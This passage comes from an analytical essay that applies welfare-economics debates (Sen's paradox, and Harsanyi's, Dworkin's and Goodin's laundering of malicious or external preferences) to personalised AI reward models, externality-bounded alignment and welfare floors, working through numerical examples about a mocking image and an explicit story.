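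Their disagreement is about what a preference is. Sen (1996) notes in *Rights* that the paradox can change how people interpret "preference" and "unanimity". Builders of personal assistants also have to decide what counts as a preference. A reward model trained on Luke's choices would learn that he refuses such deals, provided he had been offered one. A model trained on how satisfied he seems afterwards might learn that he enjoys them, and steer him towards trades he has rejected on principle. To respect his refusal, builders would need to train on the choices he would stand by.

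Trade also doesn't help the more common kind of objector. Luke accepts the deal only because Petra's discomfort amuses him, but most strangers wouldn't care whether she read the story. She would have to pay each of them to abstain, as in the bargain between Cora and Ann, and there are far too many.

### Limiting control or ignoring the objection

Saari and Petron would keep the Pareto principle and restrict rights instead. They say that a person's choice creates a strong negative externality if somebody else ranks the rejected outcome above the chosen one, with at least one other outcome in between. They prove that everyone in a Sen circle suffers at least one such externality, and that no circle can arise if people decide only when their choice causes none. Sen's circles then describe a society in which everybody's choices badly affect everybody else. They suggest that their restriction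 on rights resembles everyday practice, such as noise laws, which officials enforce against loud music only if someone minds enough to complain.

The condition takes too much away from Petra and Luke. Luke ranks "Petra gets it" first and "nobody gets it" last, with one outcome in between, so Petra may no longer refuse the story. Petra ranks "nobody" first and "Luke" last, so Luke may no longer ask for it. Only their shared preference for giving it to Petra instead of Luke remains, and that doesn't settle whether her assistant should write something she doesn't want. Measuring strength by the number of outcomes in between works especially badly for chatbots, because they can write countless variations on any answer. Almost any objector could place a few of these between the answer they dislike and the one they prefer, so nearly every choice would count as a strong externality for someone.

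The alternative is to ignore nosy preferences altogether, and Ronald Dworkin and Robert Goodin have given general arguments for doing so. Luke's enjoyment of Petra's discomfort and Petra's disgust at Luke's reading then don't count. Petra doesn't want the story and Luke does, so he gets it, and the separability proof applies again. Personal models behave this way anyway if they learn only from each user's choices about their own assistant.

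Sen reaches the same outcome by a different route. He accepts that Petra and Luke both really prefer the other arrangement, and concludes that society should sometimes refuse to act on a unanimous preference. Robert Nozick goes further and gives rights priority in every case. Chang notes that the conflict would disappear if the Pareto principle covered only people's preferences about their own lives, but he rejects that version. In his theory, a preference about someone else's life can't justify overriding that person, but two people may still make a trade they both want. For assistants, this would mean that Petra can't get Luke's assistant to refuse him, but she can ask him to change its settings.

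Sen's paradox also disappears if we assume that people don't have the preferences that cause it, but that changes the problem instead of solving it. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom leads to a version of the paradox too, and casts doubt on avoiding it by restricting the preferences people may have.

A welfare formula that ignores preferences about other people can still count most of the harms those preferences are meant to prevent. The Stanford chapter on aggregation classifies several serious wishes as nosy, including that nobody should see instructions for building a bomb, that an AI should not reveal other people's personal data, and that it should treat others fairly. Ignoring these sounds more reckless than ignoring Petra's objection to the story. But someone whom the bomb might injure has a self-regarding reason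 to object, and the formula already includes that injury. It also includes Cora's loss from the mocking image, so adding a kind colleague's dismay on her behalf would count the same harm twice.

Other people's objections are still useful as evidence of harm, since Cora may not know about the image and a small child can't complain about one. When a bystander objects that an image humiliates Cora, the developer should find out whether it does and, if so, count her loss. When Petra objects to Luke's story, the developer can check in the same way and will find that it harms nobody.

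### How common are nosy preferences about AI?

The Stanford chapter calls nosy preferences "ubiquitous" in AI, particularly in content moderation and alignment, but gives no figures. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), which analysed free-text answers from the 1,500 participants in the PRISM survey. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model, to give principles it should always follow, and to name any behaviour or content they didn't want to see.

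Truthfulness was the only common request, made by 49% of participants. Most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. Guardrails, meaning limits on what the model will say or do, were "outright controversial". Some participants wanted them, and others rejected them, sometimes as censorship or political correctness. So a developer who sets one level of guardrails for everyone will disappoint some people.

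Those results don't show how many of these people were being nosy. A participant who writes "no violent content" may mean that their own assistant shouldn't show them any, or that no assistant should show it to anybody. The question allows both readings because it asks both for principles the model will follow on every task and for content the participant doesn't want to see. People who reject guardrails might likewise want freedom for themselves or for everyone. The classification is also rough, since two people who coded the same answers reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answers averaged about 40 words, so they record what came to mind first.

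Participants often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. Someone who wants explicit stories off by default but available on request is probably not very nosy, since Luke could still have his. This is a guess, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied how much people's wishes vary, not whose conversations those wishes cover. They also note that few studies directly compare what people in different cultures want from AI, and that most of the evidence concerns attitudes and trust.

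A survey could measure nosiness directly by asking participants whether their own assistant should fulfill a request and whether a stranger's assistant should. People who would let their own assistant write an explicit story but want a stranger's to refuse are clearly nosy. So are people who don't want the story themselves and think the stranger shouldn't have it either, provided they agree that it would harm nobody. The survey could then ask that second group whether they would read the story themselves to keep it from the stranger, since Sen's circle can arise only if someone would.

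## Which preferences would welfare economists refuse to count?

Petra's disgust could outweigh Luke's enjoyment if enough people shared it, and the same is true of crueller feelings. Compared with the harmless joke, the image that mocks Cora raises Ann's welfare by 2 and lowers Cora's by 7. Suppose some colleagues also see the image and each gains 2 from it. With two colleagues, the total gain including Ann's is 6, so a developer who adds up everyone's welfare will choose the joke. With three, the total gain is 8, and the developer will choose the image even though Cora still loses 7.

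The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whom most citizens despise so much that merely knowing it exists upsets them. If the majority is big enough and prejudiced enough, removing the minority could increase total utility. The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, warned that with enough Nazis for each Jew, the policy with the highest total utility would be to kill every Jew.

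Amartya Sen traced the trouble to welfarism, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off each person is. He compared two ways to make a poorer person better off and a richer person worse off. In one, the government taxes the richer person. In the other, it lets the poorer person, who is a sadist, torture the richer one. If both leave the poorer person with a welfare of 6 and the richer person with 8, a welfarist has to call them equally good.

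In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin proposes "laundering" preferences, which means refusing to count some of them when adding up welfare. Supporters of laundering disagree about which preferences to leave out and why.

### Are such cases too far-fetched to matter?

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought laundering was unnecessary. He said critics of utilitarianism rely on fantastic cases. He accepted that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were strong enough to outweigh all their suffering, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a desire. He saw our moral intuitions as general rules, simple enough to teach and meant for ordinary life, so he wasn't troubled when they clashed with utilitarianism in a far-fetched case. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who apply economics to law, argue similarly that other people's losses will exceed a sadist's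 gain. They add that policies that frustrate cruel preferences may eventually change them.

Chang replies that Hare considers how strong the desires are but not how many people have them. Each of Cora's onlookers is mildly amused rather than fanatical, and three of them are enough. Chang also gives more ordinary cases, such as racist preferences for segregated schools or xenophobic preferences for closing a border, where counting the prejudice might tip a close decision. As for changing people's preferences, he doubts that the wrongness of genocide could depend on whether the killers might grow out of their hatred.

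There is also some evidence that spite is common enough to matter. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic experiments, such as money-burning games, in which people make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. These experiments don't show that any one person's spite outweighs a victim's suffering, but the onlooker example doesn't depend on that.

A compromise would be to give cruel pleasures less weight. Suppose Ann's extra enjoyment and each onlooker's amusement count for only a tenth of their full value, or 0.2 each. Three onlookers and Ann then no longer outweigh Cora, but 35 onlookers and Ann do, by 7.2 to 7. A smaller weight only raises the number of onlookers needed, so Chang concludes that the weight has to be zero.

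### Leaving out ill will

Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill. If I wish you well, I have a reason to help you get what you want, but my goodwill can't oblige me to help you hurt somebody else out of spite. Harsanyi described everyone as a member of one moral community. People with hostile preferences are still members, but "not with [their] whole personality", because the hostile part is excluded. Ann's wish for lunch still counts as much as Cora's, and only Ann's wish to see Cora humiliated is left out.

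Suppose Ann values the image at 5, of which 3 is for its wit and 2 is for Cora's humiliation, and values the joke's wit at 3 as well. Harsanyi would leave out the 2. The image then scores 3 − 7 = −4, against 3 for the joke. Onlookers who laugh at Cora's humiliation add nothing to the image's score, however many there are.

But some onlookers may just find the drawing funny, and would laugh as much if Cora didn't mind it. Their pleasure isn't antisocial, so it stays in the sum. With four such onlookers, the image scores 3 − 7 + 8 = 4 and beats the joke. Harsanyi's exclusion removes pleasure taken in Cora's loss itself, but the amusement of enough other onlookers can still outweigh that loss. Anyone who thinks Cora should win that case too needs a further principle, such as a right.

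Leaving out ill will alone also has odd effects on kind people. Bierbrauer, in *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded*, has a planner divide a cake between Harry, who enjoys Draco's pleasure, and Draco, who envies Harry's. To put numbers on it, suppose that each boy's own enjoyment is the square root of his share, that Harry also gains half of Draco's enjoyment, and that Draco loses half of Harry's. If $h$ is Harry's share and $d$ is Draco's, the total is

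$$\left(\sqrt{h} + \tfrac12\sqrt{d}\right) + \left(\sqrt{d} - \tfrac12\sqrt{h}\right) = \tfrac12\sqrt{h} + \tfrac32\sqrt{d}.$$

Total welfare, counting both Harry's kindness and Draco's envy, is highest when Harry gets a tenth of the cake and Draco gets the rest. If the planner ignores Draco's envy but still counts Harry's kindness, Harry's share rises only to about 31%. The planner divides the cake equally only when ignoring both. Bierbrauer points out that the planner then gives up some welfare as the boys themselves would measure it. Here, total welfare by their measure falls from 1.58 to 1.41.

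### Leaving out every preference about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a rule that covers Harry's kindness as well as Draco's envy. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. His example is a law school that admits only white students. A white applicant might support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Preferences based on favouritism or moral disapproval of how others live are also external. Dworkin argued that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences.

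Dworkin said utilitarianism appeals to people because it treats everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences (preferences about what other people get) count, someone's chances also depend on how much others like or respect them. Suppose two patients need the last dose of a medicine, and each would lose 10 units of welfare without it. One has three friends who would each lose 2 if that patient went without. If the friends' losses count, that patient gets the dose by 16 to 10. The friends mean no harm, but the other patient goes without because they have no such friends. Dworkin described this as a form of double counting.

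H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that leaving these preferences out is a form of undercounting. One of the three friends may care more about the patient's recovery than about anything she wants for herself. If the hospital ignores that, it leaves out her strongest wish while counting a selfish person's in full. Dworkin later explained that he meant "double counting" to summarize his argument, not to make it. Chang sides with Hart on this point. Each friend's concern enters the sum once, and calling it an extra count assumes that it shouldn't have entered at all.

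So the case for exclusion needs another basis, and Dworkin offered one in his later writing. A Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, because of who they are. That preference expresses a political theory that some people matter more than others. A utilitarian can't stay neutral about this theory, because it contradicts the utilitarian view that everyone's preferences matter equally.

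Chang has three criticisms of this argument. It wrongly excludes the preference of someone who wants society to follow John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice, since that theory is also a rival to utilitarianism. It fails to exclude the preference of a man who takes more pleasure in the success of people like himself, because he holds no theory. And a utilitarian can, without contradicting herself, think a theory false and still count the distress of people who believe it. However, she would then sometimes sacrifice people's own interests to views she thinks are wrong, because those views are popular.

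Chang prefers to base the exclusion on impartiality. An observer who gives equal weight to everyone's equal interests has reason to disregard any interest that consists in caring about people unequally. This applies to the Nazi, the man with tribal sympathies and the patient's friends. Harsanyi at first counted altruistic preferences but later accepted Dworkin's exclusion of them all.

Refusing to count kindness can remove the case for policies and acts that benefit others. Bierbrauer notes that one argument for subsidizing inheritance counts a bequest as a benefit to the parent as well as the child. That argument fails if we don't count the parent's altruism. Dworkin went further and excluded even personal preferences that rest on external ones, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Kaplow and Shavell object with the case of an opera singer who wouldn't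 perform for the fee alone but enjoys pleasing an audience. Suppose the recital is worth 50 to the audience, the effort is a loss of 60 to her, and the audience's enjoyment is worth 30 to her. Counting all three, the recital adds 20. Without her pleasure it loses 10, and a planner would have a reason to stop it.

Chang fixes this by counting whatever reasons people have for how they run their own lives. The singer's pleasure counts because it concerns what she herself does. Someone who for moral reasons doesn't want to come across pornography has a claim against public displays of it, but not against strangers looking at it at home. Chang excludes a moral preference only when satisfying it would impose it on someone else.

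This leaves hard cases such as a parent whose child dies. The parent's wish for the child to live is external, yet grief may ruin the parent's own life. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined a "good", and that if satisfying an external preference counted as one, every external preference would become personal. He guesses that Dworkin meant something narrower, perhaps the holder's own sensory or physical experiences. But an onlooker's gloating is also a feeling, so a utilitarian who counts the parent's grief and excludes the gloating must do so because of what each feeling is about. Harsanyi's original list makes this distinction, since it excludes ill will but not grief, but it also lets the popular patient win the medicine. No version of the rule both protects the lonely patient and gives the parent's grief its full weight.

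### Filtering preferences or filtering outcomes

Most people who worry about cruel majorities turn to rights. Goodin calls rights output filters because they rule out certain decisions, however much welfare those decisions would produce. Laundering preferences is an input filter, because it removes certain preferences before anyone adds them up. Dworkin relied on rights in practice, since a vote can't separate a citizen's personal reasons from the external ones. Rights to free speech and to personal and sexual choice protect people from decisions that a majority would probably make because of its external preferences.

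One of Goodin's two complaints about relying on rights alone is that it is hard to say what they should protect. The usual answer is conduct that affects nobody else, but nearly everything people do affects somebody else. John Stuart Mill avoided this problem by defining the private sphere as conduct that doesn't infringe the interests that ought to count as rights, but that definition can't help us decide which interests those are.

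He also objects that counting a degrading preference is itself disrespectful, whatever the decision. With two onlookers, the joke beats the image by 7 to 6, so Cora is spared, but only because the pleasure of humiliating her was slightly too small. An output filter that banned mocking images would prevent this harm, but Ann's malice could still tip a close decision among the remaining options, such as whom to invite to a team lunch. An input filter removes the malice from every comparison.

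Utilitarians start from people's preferences, so excluding some preferences needs a justification that utilitarians can accept. Goodin offers five, all drawn from people's own preferences or from the reasons for adding them up.

People's choices don't always reflect what they want. Ann might pick the image because she thinks Cora will find it funny, and be horrified to learn otherwise. Ignoring that choice respects what Ann really prefers. Harsanyi made the same distinction between the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour and the true preferences they would have with full information and careful thought. The argument is sound, but it doesn't apply if Ann knows exactly how Cora will feel.

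People can also agree to give up their meddlesome preferences together. If Ann and Cora can each mock the other, both do better when neither preference counts. Ann therefore has a selfish reason to accept the filter if she might be a target herself. Goodin admits that some minorities are so permanently outnumbered that the majority will never need such rules itself, and that only moral principle can explain why a majority tolerates rules that protect them.

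Some people have preferences about their preferences. Ann may enjoy mockery and wish she didn't, much as a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. Bierbrauer applies this to Sen's prude. A liberal prude admits that someone else's reading annoys him but doesn't want his annoyance to justify interfering, so society can ignore it with his consent, which an illiberal prude doesn't give. Goodin concedes that if preferences differ only in strength, a weak wish to be better has no priority over a strong wish to be cruel. Its priority has to come from something else, such as the person's self-respect.

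Goodin's most surprising argument is that a sadist's own desires imply respect for his victims. He compares the sadist to a driver who won't fasten his seat belt although his plans depend on staying alive. The sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than he would enjoy kicking a dog because people recognize a person's greater dignity. If public policy treated his victims like dogs, he would lose that enjoyment. So, Goodin argues, the sadist implicitly wants the state to uphold their dignity, even as he demands the opposite. The argument is ingenious but weak, because a sadist could want everybody else to respect his victim while he alone has permission not to. And an envious person like Draco can want Harry to have less cake without having any view about Harry's dignity.

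The last argument, Harsanyi's, concerns the reason for counting preferences at all. He wrote that sympathy can't require anyone to help sadists cause unnecessary suffering, "even if a very large number of sadists" would gain a great deal from it. This is the only one of the five arguments that would exclude the preferences of a sadist who is informed, powerful and contented.

The argument then depends on whether sympathy is the right starting point. Harsanyi used a different one in 1953, deriving utilitarianism from what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being Ann, Cora or any of the three onlookers. The image is worth 8 − 7 = 1 more than the joke in total, so this person would choose the image, for an average gain of 0.2. From that starting point, leaving out the onlookers' pleasure abandons the idea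 behind utilitarianism, as the philosopher Eric Rakowski objected. Chang answers that we can reject the starting point and ask what an observer with equal concern for everyone would choose. That seems right, but it means that leaving out the onlookers' pleasure rests on a moral view about equal concern, which someone who only wants people to get whatever they want has no reason to accept.

Goodin adds that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. He cites observers of village meetings in Thailand, who found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because they gave more weight to the good of the community as the discussion went on. But public discussion won't filter out what he calls "principled malevolence", since someone who believes that a group deserves to suffer will readily say so. He therefore proposes rules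 of debate that bar racist justifications from the legislature, like the courtesy rules that already stop members from insulting one another. Representatives could still vote as their racist constituents wished. Goodin accepts that these rules would be little more than a polite fiction, but thinks they would still protect people's self-respect.

### A victim who wants her abuser punished

Some wishes for someone else's loss don't look like sadism. Suppose Ann has posted the image and Cora wants their manager to suspend her. The suspension would lower Ann's welfare by 3 and raise Cora's by 4, with 1 from feeling safer at work and 3 from seeing Ann punished for what she did. If every preference counts, the suspension raises total welfare by 1. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, and Dworkin's definition covers any preference about what Ann gets, so both would seem to exclude the 3 Cora gains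 from the punishment. The suspension would then lower the total by 2, so Ann would not be suspended.

Leaving out Cora's satisfaction often does no damage, because punishment has other justifications. If suspending Ann spares other colleagues 5 units of harm from future mockery, it produces a net gain of 3 even without Cora's satisfaction. There is also a good reason to leave her satisfaction out, since counting it would mean punishing the same act more harshly when the victim is vindictive than when the victim is forgiving.

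The difficulty comes when punishment would deter nobody. If Ann is about to retire and no one else would hear of her suspension, a launderer has only her loss of 3 and Cora's gain of 1 to weigh. Many people would still think that Cora's wish for some consequence deserves more respect than an onlooker's wish for a laugh. The *Antisocial Preferences* essay similarly distinguishes punishing someone who broke a social norm from hurting them out of spite. An economist could count the wish to punish and leave out the spite, but would then need to decide whether Ann had done anything wrong. That can't be determined from people's preferences, since the majority in Williams's example may well believe that the minority has done something to deserve removal.

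### When everyone wants the forbidden outcome

Suppose Gus and Ida are both sadists. Each loses 3 from being in pain and gains 5 from the other's pain. The laundered total leaves out the gains of 5.

| | Gus | Ida | Total | Laundered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody suffers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both suffer | 2 | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| Only Ida suffers | 5 | −3 | 2 | −3 |
| Only Gus suffers | −3 | 5 | 2 | −3 |

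Rather than have neither of them suffer, Gus and Ida would both prefer that they both suffer. The laundered total ranks that outcome last, which violates the Pareto principle. Similarly, Luke and Petra both preferred an arrangement that was ruled out by each person's right to choose what to read.

Kaplow and Shavell proved that this can happen to any method of ranking outcomes that takes account of anything besides how well off each person is, provided the method responds smoothly to small changes. Laundering is one such method, because it takes account of where people's welfare comes from. The proof has three steps:

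1. The method must rank some pair of outcomes differently even though everyone is equally well off in both. For example, Gus and Ida each end up at 2 if both suffer, and also if nobody suffers and each gets a cake worth 2. The laundered totals are −6 and 4.
2. Make the lower-ranked outcome slightly better for everyone. If each also gets a biscuit worth 0.1, pain with biscuits leaves both at 2.1 and has a laundered total of −5.8.
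3. If the improvement is small enough, the ranking stays the same. Cake without pain still leads by 4 to −5.8, although Gus and Ida would both prefer pain with biscuits, by 2.1 to 2.

Kaplow and Shavell concluded that fairness should have no independent weight in judging any policy, even where people disagree and the Pareto principle doesn't apply. They would count a taste for fairness only as they would count a taste for cake, and they would count sadistic pleasure too. Shavell had earlier suggested that the pleasure of battering someone might not belong in social welfare, and several other economists have said the same about a criminal's gains.

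Someone who favours laundering can accept the violation, as Sen did with his two readers, and stop Gus and Ida. But laundering was originally meant to protect people like Cora from other people's malice, and here the ban leaves both people it protects worse off by their own account.

### A right that people can give up

Chang tries to avoid the choice by limiting when fairness applies. In his view, principles of fairness exist to settle whose interests should give way when people disagree, so they have nothing to settle when everyone prefers the same outcome. Harsanyi and Dworkin both justified excluding some preferences as a way to protect the person whom others would disadvantage, and their reasons don't apply when nobody is worse off. Chang also quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who said that malicious preferences "have no claim on us". We can refuse such a claim without telling Gus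 that he doesn't really enjoy what he enjoys.

So Chang gives everyone a right to the fair outcome and lets them waive it together, much as Allan Gibbard let people trade their rights. With any complete measure of fairness, such as the laundered total, the choice works like this:

1. Find the fairest available outcome.
2. If there is no other outcome that everyone prefers, choose it.
3. Otherwise, collect all the outcomes that everyone prefers to it, and start again with only those.

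For Gus and Ida, the fairest outcome is that nobody suffers. Chang would let them suffer together because both prefer it, but he would never let only one of them suffer, because that person would object. In Ann and Cora's office, the fairest outcome is the joke. Cora doesn't prefer the image, so she gets the joke however many onlookers there are.

Chang's example shows that waiving a right for one purpose doesn't make malice count for others. Suppose Luke and Petra must settle who reads the story and how to divide a sum of money that each would enjoy equally. Luke dislikes Petra and would enjoy seeing her poor. If only their personal preferences count, Luke reads and they split the money equally. Both would rather have Petra read, so she reads instead. They still split the money equally, because Petra has agreed to no other change. A utilitarian who counted Luke's malice would give him more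 than half.

Kaplow and Shavell's proof doesn't rule out this method, because the proof assumes that rankings change smoothly, and small changes can make this method's rankings jump. Chang ranks cake without pain above pain without biscuits, since Gus and Ida are equally well off either way and the cake is fairer. Adding a biscuit each, or even a crumb, moves pain to the top. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a penny could change the whole basis for judging a policy. Chang replies that the penny can decide whether anybody loses out to satisfy another person's malice, and that this is a difference in kind. He also shows that any rule giving one principle absolute priority over another jumps in the same way. For example, Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off person first, and using the next worst-off to break ties, ranks welfare levels of 1 and 9 above 1 and 5, but ranks 1.01 and 5.01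 above both. That rule considers only welfare, so the smoothness assumption would exclude many theories that have nothing to do with laundering.

His method also violates a condition related to Arrow's independence condition, because the ranking of two outcomes can depend on what else is possible. Suppose there is one copy of the story, in a language that only Petra can read. Petra doesn't want to read it, so the fair choice is that nobody does. Then Luke finds a dictionary that would let him read it. The fairest outcome is now that Luke reads the story, but both of them would rather Petra read it, so she gets it. The dictionary reverses the ranking of "Petra reads it" and "nobody does", though Luke never uses it. Chang defends this as realistic, since Petra gives up her right only because the threat of Luke reading is real. Someone who thinks people shouldn't have to give up a right to avoid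 such threats will be less comfortable with it.

Checking whether everyone prefers some alternative would be hopeless in a large society. Somebody will nearly always prefer the fair outcome, if only on principle, so Chang suggests choosing it unless a unanimous improvement is easy to find. The Pareto principle would then rarely affect the choice, which creates a problem for Gus and Ida. If a stranger called Walt hates the thought of what they do, their arrangement no longer has everyone's support, and the fair outcome is again that nobody suffers. Walt's objection is the sort of external preference that laundering was supposed to remove.

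Chang notes that the requirement of unanimous consent can be relaxed to let people waive the right more often. A natural version would require consent only from people whose lives the arrangement changes. Gus and Ida could then go ahead, and nobody could use Cora's loss for fun without her consent. But someone would have to separate the people an arrangement affects from those who merely mind it. This is Dworkin's distinction again, and the grieving parent is still a borderline case.

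## Can a personal reward model be cleared of preferences for harming others?

Goodin, Harsanyi and Dworkin all wanted to launder a sum over everybody's welfare, in which the victim's loss still counted. A personal reward model contains no such sum. It scores outputs for one user, so when a developer removes that user's malice, nothing in the model stands for the victim. (Gârbacea uses "preference laundering" for a different problem, in which a system gradually shifts its users' wishes towards its own objectives.)

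### Striking out the malice leaves a tie

Ann gets 5 points from the image mocking Cora, 2 of them from the humiliation, and 3 points from the harmless joke. Cora loses 7 points from the image. If the developer removes Ann's 2 points for humiliation, the joke still wins easily when both women's points are added together. In Ann's own reward model, which leaves out Cora's loss, the image and the joke tie at 3.

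Once laundering leaves the image and the joke tied, the behavior of Ann's assistant depends on the model that training started from. When the image leads by 2, fairly hard training ($\beta = 5$) makes the assistant choose it practically every time, but a tie leaves the starting model's odds unchanged. If the starting model made such images once in a hundred requests, Ann's assistant returns to that rate, which is a big improvement for Cora. If it made them half the time, Cora still loses 3.5 per request on average. Laundering therefore restores the protection the shared starting model offered but adds none. The tie also breaks easily without any malice. If Ann finds the image slightly wittier than the joke, at 3.2 against 3, hard training ($\beta = 10$) from even starting odds produces the image 88% of the time.

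Dworkin's wider rule does worse here because it removes kind preferences too. That makes sense in a sum of everyone's preferences, which already counts Cora's loss, but in a personal model the user's kindness may be the only thing protecting Cora. Suppose a user gives Cora's welfare half the weight of her own. She picks the joke even if the image's wit is worth 5 to her, but if the developer removes her concern for Cora, her model prefers the image. A developer who launders a user's preferences should therefore remove only ill will, as Harsanyi first proposed.

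Cora is safe only if the developer also counts her loss or bars the image. If the developer counts her loss of 7, laundering doesn't change the choice, because the image scores 5 − 7 = −2 even with Ann's malice left in. Laundering can change the choice when the harm is small. If a milder image caused Cora a loss of only 1, it would score 5 − 1 = 4 with the malice left in and beat the joke, but with the malice removed it would score 2 and lose to the joke.

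### Removing choices from the training data

A developer can change the data, the reward model, or the step that trains the assistant to score highly. The simplest change to the data is to delete Ann's cruel choices. Suppose her record holds ten comparisons between a mocking image and a harmless one, and she picked the mocking one nine times. A model fitted to all ten favours mockery. If the developer deletes those nine choices, only her vote for a harmless image remains, and the fitted model would predict that she always prefers harmless images. A colleague who picked the mocking image all ten times would have no comparisons left, so his model would learn no preference either way, and his assistant would be more permissive than Ann's even though he made more cruel choices.

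Deleting all ten comparisons avoids this, but the model still scores mockery. Methods that share data between users predict choices that a user has never made, as PAL did for the user who had never compared anything with a blunt answer. If Ann likes sarcastic captions, and the system places mocking images close to sarcastic ones, her score for mockery rises again even though her record contains no cruel choices. She can also ask for an image that mocks Cora, and deleting her old choices doesn't train the assistant to refuse.

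### Adding a shared part to the score

The developer could instead leave Ann's data alone and add a term that is the same for every user:

$$r_{\text{Ann}}(y) = v_{\text{Ann}}(y) + s(y)$$

Gârbacea describes reward models that split the score into user-specific and universal components, but they are meant to predict users' choices more accurately while preserving what people agree on about quality. To protect Cora, the shared term $s$ must include her loss. If $s$ is −7 for the image and 0 for the joke, Ann's scores become −2 and 3.

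A strong enough preference can still outweigh any fixed penalty, as it would if Ann preferred the image by 10 instead of 2. The penalty and the personal score are also on different scales, because a Bradley–Terry fit works from how often people choose something, not how much they gain from it. A user who picks mockery 99 times out of 100 gets a gap of 4.6, and one who picks it every time gets a gap with no upper limit unless the developer constrains the fit. A user can therefore overwhelm the shared part just by being consistent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a related result for pooled training. When annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the more a person exaggerates the strength of their preferences, the better the resulting model always suits them. A developer can keep the personal part from overwhelming the shared part by capping how far apart it may place any two outputs.

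Somebody also has to supply the −7, and if annotators do, it depends on what they notice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that when most annotators are insensitive to something like sexually demeaning images, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing annotators whom the harm affects directly, since those people tend to know more about it. In cases of serious disagreement, they add, a developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That would protect Cora, but it would also let Petra stop Luke's story.

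### Limiting other people's losses

A limit avoids the problem of outweighing. User $n$'s assistant looks for the output with the highest personal score, but only among outputs that cost other people no more than a set amount $b$:

$$\max_{y}\; v_n(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \ne n} e_{in}(y) \ge -b$$

As before, $e_{in}(y)$ is the effect on person $i$ of what user $n$'s assistant does. With $b = 1$, the mocking image is not allowed, whether Ann would gain 2 or 200 from it. The developer also doesn't need to know Cora's exact loss, only to have good reason to think that it exceeds 1. A ban on a whole class of outputs, such as sexual images of real people made without their consent, applies the same idea without any calculation.

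Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a limit of this kind for a shared model, which they call externality-bounded alignment. It chooses the impact $\psi$, their summary of everything the model does to people, that solves

$$\max_{\psi}\; \sum_n w_n\,\theta_n \cdot \psi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar\theta_{-n} \cdot \psi \;\ge\; \bar\theta_{-n} \cdot \psi_0 - b_n \;\text{ for every person } n.$$

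$\theta_n$ represents what person $n$ cares about, and $w_n$ is that person's weight. $\bar\theta_{-n}$ is the weighted average of what everybody except $n$ cares about, $\psi_0$ is a reference such as the current model's impact, and $b_n$ is a tolerance. The method looks for the behaviour that gives the highest total welfare, on the condition that, for each person $n$, the average welfare of everybody else falls no more than $b_n$ below what the reference gives them. With a tolerance of zero, accommodating one person can't make the rest worse off on average, while a very large tolerance imposes no limit.

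To see what this blocks, suppose one shared assistant makes the images for Ann's whole office. The joke is the reference, everyone has equal weight, and the tolerance is zero. The mocking image gives Ann and each onlooker 2 more than the joke does, and Cora 7 less.

| Amused onlookers | Total change | Change for everyone except Ann | Externality bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −3 | Blocks the image |
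| 3 | +1 | −1 | Blocks the image |
| 4 | +3 | +1 | Allows the image |

A simple sum would choose the image with three onlookers, but the image fails the bound until there are four. At zero tolerance, an outcome fails only if one person gains more than the whole group does. With three onlookers, Ann gains 2 and the group gains 1, so the image fails. The bound therefore rules out outcomes where one person gains and everyone else loses, but it still allows a large enough group to gain by harming one person.

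The same paper has a better tool for Cora, a welfare floor, which requires each person's own welfare to stay above a set level. Setting Cora's floor 1 point below her welfare with the joke rules out the image, however many people laugh. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the choices that 2,387 people made between chatbot answers. Both ordinary pooled training and a model that maximized total welfare left some of these people worse off than picking answers at random would have. Floors prevented this. Average welfare fell as the floors rose, mostly because of a few people whose floors were hard to meet. The comparison did not include the externality bound.

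Both methods apply to a model's average effect across all requests, so an assistant that helps Cora all year could mock her once and still leave her above her floor. If the reference is the current office assistant and it already mocks her every day, another mocking image is no loss under the externality bound.

### What changes without a shared model

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure one person's effect on another by how much the shared model would change if that person's data were missing. If every user has a separate model, deleting Ann's data changes nothing in Cora's assistant, so this measure is zero even while Ann's assistant mocks Cora. A version for personal models has to measure the effects of the outputs, so the limit above uses $e_{in}$.

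A separate limit on each assistant also doesn't guarantee Cora a floor. If each assistant may do her at most 1 unit of harm, ten colleagues can each post an image that does her 0.9 units, for a total of 9, which is more than Ann's original image did. A floor on a shared model covers everything the model does to her, but with personal models, someone would have to track the total harm from all the assistants, including those that other companies run.

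Estimating the effects is difficult even with a shared model. To check their estimates, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effects of people on one another twice, each time from a random half of the choices. For kidney allocation, with about 480 choices per person, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90. For chatbot answers, with 57 choices per person, the correlation was only 0.39. A limit based on such noisy estimates would often block the wrong outputs. The method also represents each chatbot answer by 15 features, and if none of them records whether an answer demeans a named person, a limit based on those features cannot account for that harm.

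### Reading motives from choices

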